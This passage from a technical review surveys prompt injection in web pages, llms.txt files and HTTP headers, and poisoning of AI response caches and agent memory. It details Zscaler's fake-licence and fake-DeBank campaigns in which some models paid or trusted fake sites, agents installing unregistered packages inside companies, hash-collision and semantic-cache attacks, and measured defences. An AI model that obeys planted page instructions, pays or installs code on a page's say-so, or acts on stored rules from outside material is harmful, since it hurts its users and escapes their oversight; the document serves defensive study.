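Few AI systems seem to read llms.txt files, so an instruction planted in one will usually go unread. Common Crawl cites a study by Ahrefs, a company that analyses search traffic, in which 97 per cent of these files received no requests.

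Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI systems, but nearly all of these headers only pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those sites sent pranks.

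Andrews's team also tested how Claude models running in Claude Code responded to headers the team had written. Everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was online, exposed the models to the headers, but by default the models didn't act on them. When the user told the model to follow the site's directions, it did so in seven of nine runs. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the user's wording can matter more than the header's.

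| Scan | Archive | What the researchers searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | October 2025 | 1.2 billion pages | Instructions on 9,676 pages, or 1 in 124,000 |
| Google | November 2025 to February 2026 | Pages in several versions of the archive | Malicious cases up 32%, no counts |
| Common Crawl | July 2026 | 584,107 llms.txt files | Four genuine injections, or 1 in 146,000 |
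| Andrews | September 2026 | Headers of 217 million responses | Injection attempts from 30 sites |

The two later scans can't confirm the growth Google measured, because each covers a single archive and a different kind of text. The similar rates in the first and third rows are partly a coincidence, since one counts pages and the other counts files that sites publish once.

### Scams and unclaimed software names

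*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, uncovered by the security company Zscaler, that were more serious than the pranks. The attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages, so they were working on the second step, reading, as well as the first.

One page imitated the documentation of a software library and included instructions that coding agents had to pay three dollars in cryptocurrency for a licence key to fix an error. Zscaler ran its own agent against the page with 26 language models, and four of them paid. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing agents to treat it as the real one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference. When Zscaler supplied the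 genuine site for comparison, no model made this mistake.

Of the field reports, the DeBank case comes closest to cache poisoning. The attackers wanted a wrong answer to a question many people might ask: which site is the real one? An assistant with a semantic cache could then pass the same false address to the next person who asked. But Zscaler ran its tests in an isolated environment, and Mascellino does not mention a cache or a real user whose agent paid.

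There is evidence that published text changes what agents do inside real companies even when nobody has planted an instruction. Alon Hertz examined 8,265 llms.txt and similar files on 6,214 domains of defence contractors, large companies and technology firms. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, reports that 120 of the files named software packages or domains that nobody had registered. Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that only sent a signal when installed.

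The first signal came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and dozens more followed. The packages recorded which program had started each installation. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, names Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the agents that install such code.

This can be consistent with the finding that hardly anyone requests llms.txt files, because an agent setting up a supplier's software has a reason to open that supplier's documentation, while a general crawler may ignore it. The agents might also have found the same package names on the suppliers' ordinary web pages. Either way, public text led agents on company networks to install a stranger's code, and that text contained none of the phrases that the injection scans search for.

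These installations made lasting changes to the companies' computers, but the accounts include no case of an agent storing an answer or a note and later using it for someone else.

### What the scans miss

All the counts are lower bounds, since searches for known phrases miss instructions that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the instructions in their collection try to replace the model's task. That partly reflects their method, which looked for wording typical of such attempts. Their search can miss text in other languages, disguised text and subtle persuasion. Common Crawl's researchers acknowledge that they don't know what share of real cases their word lists catch.

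A phrase search can't detect a plain falsehood, such as a wrong closing time on the museum's page, so counts of injections don't measure how much published content could poison a cache.

The scans also cover only text, so they may underestimate the risk to agents that work from screenshots or other images of a page, as Khodayari and colleagues point out. The scans would miss the altered photographs used in the experiments by Dobre and colleagues and by Bouzidi and colleagues.

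Most social media, including most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X, is also missing because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google acknowledged that people had seen injections on social media but left them for a separate study, which it doesn't appear to have published yet. This is a large gap, because anyone can post on social media without owning a website, and a popular post can reach many agents quickly.

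A site can also show one page to an AI agent and another to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues say that Common Crawl would not capture this. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they took the visitor for an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Some servers therefore already make the distinction, though this doesn't show that they served the crawler different content. Common Crawl's archive might therefore include a page meant for all AI bots, but it would not include one meant only for a particular company's agent.

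### No documented case of the whole path

The scans show that people publish instructions for AI systems, and Hertz's packages show that agents on real networks act on what suppliers publish. But none of the scans, news reports or experiments described so far documents a case in which a shared cache stored an answer changed by a planted page and then served it to another user.

The scans couldn't have found such a case even if it had happened, because the crawlers retrieve only the page, and the cache entry and the later request exist only on the operator's servers. To document the whole path, an operator would have to record which pages the agent read before each stored answer and which later requests reused that answer.

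## Tests of defences and the safeguards in use

Operators can close most of the known gaps in caches that match identical inputs at little cost. Semantic caches are harder to protect because a defence has to reject poisoned answers without rejecting so many good ones that the cache stops saving money. Few tests of either kind of cache cover a false answer or note that came from a web page.

### Exact-match caches

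Prefix caches and most multimodal caches should reuse a result only when the input is identical. Four measures help to ensure this.

| Measure | Failure it removes | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete serialisation | Images with different shapes or colours produce the same bytes | A weak hash gives different bytes the same key | Not measured separately |
| Cryptographic hash (SHA-256) | An attacker computes two inputs with the same key | Information left out of the bytes stays missing from the key | 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token |
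| Secret random starting value | An attacker prepares a collision in advance | If the hash is weak, anyone who learns the secret can prepare collisions again | No extra computing time, but servers with a common cache must share the secret |
| Separate keys per tenant | One tenant's request retrieves another's entry | A tenant reuses its own bad entry | About 1.3 microseconds per request, plus lost sharing |

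SHA-256 takes about ten times as long to compute as the function vLLM used before. Wu, Ying and colleagues, citing vLLM's documentation, put the extra delay at 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. That is at most half a millisecond for an average web page of 2,500 tokens and 25 milliseconds for a research paper of 125,000. The measurement on vLLM's forum implies about 56 nanoseconds per token. Operators can reduce the work by hashing larger blocks, or hide the delay by computing hashes on the main processor while the graphics chip runs the model.

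A secret random value adds even less overhead. An attacker who doesn't know it can't compute a collision in advance, and has to send requests to the service and watch for hits. For a cache of 50,000 entries averaging 400 tokens, Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that this would take about 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) messages and cost about $88 million in model charges, compared with the roughly five US cents they spent computing a collision in advance.

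The system separates tenants by giving each one a secret salt, so that a tenant's keys differ from everyone else's even for identical text. The main drawback is that tenants can no longer share cached entries. A server that Addagada tested produced its first new token after 33 milliseconds when a request began with 2,119 cached tokens, and after 150 milliseconds when the cache was empty. With separate keys, each tenant has to wait the longer time at least once before it can reuse its own entry.

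Addagada proposes avoiding most of this loss by keeping the application's standard instructions in a shared cache and adding the salt only where tenants' requests begin to differ. Addagada estimates that this would keep 93 per cent of the benefit of full sharing, but extrapolated the figure from other measurements and didn't run the design. A page that an agent opens comes after the user's question, so it would fall in the private part of the cache. An operator who can't change the serving software can instead start each prompt with an identifier unique to the tenant, which separates the caches but gives up all sharing between tenants.

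Addagada designed the salt to protect privacy. In a simulation, it cut the success rate of attempts to discover other tenants' prompts from 100 per cent to zero, though Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. The same separation should stop a colliding entry from passing between tenants if the hash is strong, but Addagada didn't test poisoning.

### What separating tenants leaves in place

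Separate cache keys limit who can receive a bad entry, but they don't remove it. If Ana and Ben belong to different tenants, Ben no longer gets Ana's stored answer about the museum. Ana still gets it if she asks again, and so do any colleagues who share her tenant's semantic cache. Ben's agent may also read the same page and store the same wrong closing time in his own cache.

An agent's own conversation raises a similar problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code resends the full context, including every earlier tool result, with each new message. If a tool returned a misleading page at the first step, the page is normally still in the model's input at the twentieth. The prefix cache only reduces the computation needed to process it. Clearing the cache wouldn't help, because Claude Code would resend the page and the system would recompute the same KV states.

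Giving each user a separate cache would also remove most of the savings from semantic caching, and Wu, Wang and colleagues regard this loss as a basic obstacle to isolation. Most of the defences researchers have tested therefore keep the shared cache and try to recognise poisoned answers in it.

### Thresholds, embeddings and a language-model check

The simplest defence is to raise the similarity threshold. In the customer-service experiment by Wu, Ying and colleagues, this reduced hits on both poisoned and genuine entries. Zhang, Yao and colleagues measured the trade-off by raising the threshold until the cache rejected 5 per cent of legitimate hits, where the stored answer suits the new question. This blocked 95.5 per cent of the poisoned entries produced by an automated search, which often contain odd strings of text, but only 24 and 37 per cent of two kinds written in fluent language.

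A better embedding model might separate the questions more clearly. Wu, Ying and colleagues compared three OpenAI models and found that the largest had a lower poisoned hit rate when the cache held few entries. They don't report how many genuine questions each model matched, so the largest may just match fewer questions of any kind. It also costs 6.5 times as much as the smallest.

The researchers also had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, review each cache hit before the user received the answer. The model checked whether the match kept the meaning of the question and whether it introduced misleading information. With this review, the average poisoned hit rate fell from 66 to 27 per cent.

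That is a large reduction, but the results don't include a legitimate hit rate for this check. A program that rejected three out of five hits at random would have lowered the poisoned rate by about the same amount. The check also adds 0.2 to 3 seconds before the answer begins, which could cancel the cache's speed advantage. The cache would still save money, because the small model costs about 0.13 per cent as much as GPT-4.5, the large model that Wu, Ying and colleagues used for comparison.

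### What an F1 score of 0.87 means

Wu, Wang and colleagues judged detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious items that the detector flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. For example, a detector with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.85 scores 0.89.

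They first tried three older kinds of filter that examine each request on its own. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 0.37. It flagged nearly every malicious request, but most of the requests it flagged were harmless. Rewording each request before it reached the model scored 0.53, and a vote among three programs that look for injected instructions scored 0.50. Rewording and voting both caught at least 95 per cent of requests with a plain injected instruction, but at most 56 per cent of requests that steered the model in other ways.

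Their own detector measures the perplexity of the stored answer, meaning how unexpected it is as a reply to the new user's question. If someone asks for the world's highest mountain and the cache returns a text about Mount Fuji, the perplexity is high and the detector flags the hit. The detector scored about 0.87 overall, and between 0.80 and 0.92 depending on the type of attack.

Many of the 100 test questions were factual, which suits this method. Wu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail on matters of opinion. For example, if someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, an answer that promotes an obscure brand can sound natural.

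An F1 score also depends on how many malicious items the test contains. Suppose a detector catches 85 per cent of poisoned hits and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of legitimate ones. If one hit in 1,000 is poisoned, 100,000 hits include 100 poisoned ones. The detector catches 85 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real and its F1 score is about 0.03. False alarms are less of a problem for a cache than for most security systems, because each one only requires the model to generate a fresh answer. An operator therefore learns more from the poisoned and legitimate hit rates, reported side by side, than from a single score.

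### LaCache

*LaCache* (August 2026) reports both rates. Its designers reasoned that an attacker has much more control over the wording of a malicious question than over the wording of the model's answer. When a new question matches one in the cache, LaCache generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compares them with the opening of the stored one. If the two openings are similar enough, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model finishes the fresh one.

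The designers compared LaCache with three other defences. The poisoned hit rates in the table cover only requests that had already made the model produce the attacker's answer.

| Defence | Poisoned hits: optimised collision | Poisoned hits: steering without an injection | Poisoned hits: injected instruction | Poisoned hits: false background | Legitimate hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
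| Perplexity of the question | 65% | 87% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| Detector of Wu, Wang and colleagues | 52% | 58% | 72% | 41% | 95% |
| Language-model judge | 1% | 47% | 44% | 87% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0% | 4% | 1% | 14% | 93% |

The detector with the F1 score of 0.87 did much worse in this test, where the attacks were optimised to keep perplexity low. It let through 41 to 72 per cent of poisoned hits. The language-model judge easily recognised the optimised collisions, whose stored questions can be unrelated to the user's, but it missed many of the others, which contained the user's question word for word.

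With a smaller embedding model, LaCache still stopped nearly all the attacks in the main test, but legitimate hits fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Legitimate hits also fell when the model varied its wording more, because two good answers to the same question then began differently.

The check adds about 109 milliseconds per question, or 69 if a smaller model writes the 20 tokens. *LaCache* estimates that an operator would keep between 73 and 97 per cent of the computing that an unprotected cache saves, depending on how often questions hit the cache and how long the answers are.

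LaCache comes with a proof that it detects attacks with high probability if the false answer differs clearly in meaning from the true one and the difference appears at the start. An attack that placed the harmful text later in the answer succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts. In 29 of the 34 successful attempts, the correct answer came first, and the harmful text often contradicted it, so an attentive reader might have noticed something wrong.

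A false answer can also differ from a true one by only a word or two, as with "the museum closes at eight" and "the museum closes at five". LaCache's designers acknowledge that their proof does not cover subtle misinformation.

### The validity check of September 2026

Zhang, Yao and colleagues look for signs of tampering in the stored question. A poisoned question has to resemble the victim's question and also contain something that produces the false answer. If a program deletes that added part, the rest should resemble the victim's question more closely.

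The defence therefore creates shortened versions of each stored question and measures the largest increase in similarity, which the paper calls Deletion Gain:

DG(*k*, *q*) = max cos(*E*(*s*), *E*(*q*)) − cos(*E*(*k*), *E*(*q*))

Here *k* is the stored question, *q* is the new one, *E* gives a text's embedding, and the maximum is over all shortened versions *s* of *k*. In one poisoned entry, a deletion raised the similarity from 0.974 to 0.996. For an ordinary question about the name of John Adams's wife, every deletion lowered it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues prove that the gain stays positive if a shortened version comes close enough to the genuine question inside the poisoned one.

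Polite phrases cause false alarms. For example, removing the first sentence from the stored question "Please tell me. what is the longest english word in the dictionary" raises its similarity to another person's question from 0.939 to 0.986. A second test, the Answer Check, estimates whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer by checking whether they reappear in it and whether deleting them lowers the question's similarity to it. Neither happens here, so the cache serves the answer. On questions with harmless added phrases, Deletion Gain alone wrongly rejected 48 to 94 per cent of hits, compared with 6 to 13 per cent when the Answer Check was added.

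The system prepares the shortened versions when it stores an entry, so checking a hit takes 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds and doesn't require a call to a language model. Each entry needs 11 to 104 extra kilobytes, or up to about 100 megabytes for the 1,000 entries that GPTCache holds by default.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared their check with seven other defences, each set to reject about 5 per cent of legitimate hits. They used three kinds of poisoned entries, with about 800 of each. The table shows the share of entries that matched the victim's question, passed the defence and delivered a poisoned answer.

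| Defence | Short, fluent questions | Questions with a false answer added | Optimised collisions | Added delay per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% | None |
| Higher threshold | 22.0% | 48.6% | 4.1% | None |
| Perplexity of the question | 27.8% | 78.8% | 53.1% | 79 ms |
| Agreement among three embedding models | 21.1% | 49.6% | 1.3% | 21 ms |
| Secret text added before embedding | 18.4% | 27.6% | 0% | None |
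| Filter for harmful text | 21.3% | 39.2% | 0% | 57 ms |
| Language-model judge | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0% | 4,440 ms |
| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0% | 109 ms |
| Validity check | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.02 ms |

Most of the defences stopped the optimised collisions. The secret text, for instance, changes every embedding, so an attack fitted to the original embeddings fails. It is much less effective against fluent questions, which remain similar with or without the secret.

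LaCache let through 44.9 per cent of the entries with an added false answer, far more than in its designers' tests. The attacker's answers in those earlier tests included advertisements and refusals, whereas here they were usually normal replies with a wrong name, date or place. Both LaCache and the validity check looked best in tests by their own designers, so LaCache's weaker results in another group's test are a reason for similar caution about the validity check.

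Attackers who know how the check works can do somewhat better. Zhang, Yao and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the exact rule and thresholds and could revise each attempt after seeing its score. At least one attempt got past the check for 67 per cent of targets, but changes that avoided detection usually also stopped the model from giving the false answer. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 26.2 per cent to 2.5 per cent. An attacker who also knew the victim's exact wording succeeded for 8.7 per cent of targets, compared with 58.7 per cent without the defence.

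On recorded real prompts, the check rejected 5.0 to 5.9 per cent of legitimate hits, close to its target, but it is poor at finding ordinary mismatches. On prompts from the chatbot comparison site, 84.2 per cent of hits were invalid. The check rejected 30.6 per cent of all hits there, and most of those it rejected were invalid, but so were roughly 78 per cent of those it accepted. On search queries, 85.8 per cent of hits were invalid, and the check rejected only 3.5 per cent of all hits. The check finds signs that somebody has steered an answer, and most wrong hits have no such signs.

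#### Answers drawn from fetched pages

The validity check assumes that the cache key is the full text of a single request and contains everything the attacker supplied. Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out that in some applications the key covers only the latest message in a conversation. An attacker can then put the steering text in an earlier message, where a defence that inspects only the key will miss it.

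For the same reason, the test can't detect errors that come from a fetched page, although the paper doesn't discuss this case. In the museum example, the error comes from the page, so deleting words from Ana's question doesn't reveal it.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues recommend including everything the attacker controls in the cache key. A web agent would then have to open the pages before checking the cache, which would remove much of the saving from caching.

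The other defences would probably work poorly too. "Eight o'clock" is a natural reply to a question about closing time, so its perplexity is low. If LaCache's fresh answer came from an agent that had read the same page, it would begin the same way as the stored one. If it came from a small model that hadn't read any page, the model might not know the museum's hours.

### Controls on reading and memory

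An operator can also act earlier, when the agent reads a page or decides what to remember. Preserving a page's structure seems to help, because plain text was the riskiest format in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues. They didn't measure how much protection a deliberately designed format could give.

Huang and colleagues say that agents are warier of content that arrives through a tool. If they are right, labelling text with its source might also help, but they haven't tested source labels separately.

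One test used a written reminder placed before and after the user's message. When an agent read outside material, the reminder told it not to save rules from that material without the user's explicit confirmation. In a later session, the reminder told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on a stored rule in a way that might disclose information. The test covered only the planted calendar rule.

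| Agent | Format | Saved the rule, no reminder | Saved the rule, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Image | 65.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Code | PDF | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Code | Plain text | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| OpenClaw | Image | 50.0% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | PDF | 53.3% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | Plain text | 100% | 66.7% |

With the reminder, agents saved almost none of the rules they found in images and PDFs, but it helped much less with plain text. Once a rule was in memory, the reminder made hardly any difference. Claude Code followed the stored rule in 96.7 per cent of later sessions with or without the reminder, and OpenClaw's rate fell only from 97.8 to 96.7 per cent. This may be because agents mistake a stored rule for the user's own preference, but Huang and colleagues don't establish the cause.

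Preventing the agent from saving the rule still reduces the total harm. For PDFs on Claude Code, multiplying the saving rate by the later-session rate gives about an 81 per cent chance of a leak without the reminder and 6 per cent with it. The agents answered the original questions about as well with the reminder as without it. The results suggest that confirmation matters most when an agent saves a note. An application could enforce this in its own code by keeping rules from outside material out of memory until the user approves them, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that stronger version.

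Expiry and deletion limit the damage after bad content has been stored, although copies of a planted instruction may remain in other notes. To clean up after a bad page, an operator needs a record of all the notes and stored answers that came from it, and has to block the page so the agent doesn't store the same content again.

### Cache policies at the large providers

The large providers keep their business customers' prefix caches separate, but they draw the boundary at different levels. OpenAI's *API prompt caching* confirms that organisations don't share caches. Google limits the cache for Claude models on its cloud to a single project, and Microsoft doesn't share caches between Azure subscriptions.

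These boundaries separate one developer's account from another. A company that builds a travel assistant may have thousands of users under one account, and by default their requests can reuse the same prefix cache. OpenAI lets the developer assign a separate cache key to each customer or user, which keeps reuse within that group. Separate keys are meant to make billing clearer and protect privacy by preventing one customer from using trial prompts to learn what others have sent, but they don't check whether a cached page is true.

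Cache lifetimes also mean different things at different providers. If a customer has an agreement that Anthropic won't retain their data, Anthropic holds the KV states and their hashes in memory until the entry expires and then promptly deletes them, though some models are excepted. At OpenAI, the lifetime a developer chooses is only a minimum, so choosing the shorter one doesn't set a deadline for deletion.

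None of these policies covers a semantic cache that a developer adds in front of the model. The developer's settings determine how that cache is shared and when its entries expire.

### Searching a stored copy of the web

OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* noted in September 2025 that browsing increases the amount of untrusted text that its programming agent, Codex, reads. Anthropic's web fetch tool restricts which addresses the model can open, mainly to prevent data theft. Another approach is to let the agent search copies that the provider has already collected instead of live websites.

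Codex uses cached web search by default, according to *Codex CLI Web Search Integration and Knowledge-Augmented Agents* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide by an independent developer. Users can switch to live search or turn web search off. Live search carries some risk. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Indexed Web Search* that the security company Cymulate disclosed in May 2026 how a crafted web page, combined with a second weakness, could make Codex run an attacker's program on Windows.

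ChatGPT has a similar option for some business, education and government-regulated customers. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains that, with this option on, ChatGPT uses only pages in OpenAI's index or cache. Some regulated workspaces have it on from the start, and administrators elsewhere may be able to turn it on through Lockdown Mode, a stricter security setting.

When an agent reads a stored copy of a page, it doesn't contact the attacker's website during the search, so the site can't tailor its response to that agent or change the page at the last moment. The attacker also has to get the page into the index first. OpenAI says new, rarely visited and "low-signal" pages may be missing, so a page created for a single attack is harder to use. The search is also less likely to send the user's query to an outside company, which is one of the option's stated purposes.

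But the index consists of pages that a crawler collected from the public web. If a page contained a false statement or a planted instruction when the crawler visited, the indexed copy can contain it too. Many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found had been online for months, long enough for a crawler to collect them. A website could also show OpenAI's crawler a different page from the one people see.

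Vaughan says pages in Codex's cached mode are "sanitised" before the agent sees them. OpenAI does not promise this for ChatGPT's offline search, and warns that stored pages can still contain inaccurate or outdated information and malicious instructions. It advises users to check the cited sources.

The index is also a shared store, like the retrieval collections in the earlier experiments. One bad copy can reach everyone whose search returns it, even if their prefix caches are separate. It can also outlast the original page, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee when it will refresh any given address. If the museum corrects its opening hours, ChatGPT may keep reading the old ones from its stored copy, and the search results may not show how old that copy is.
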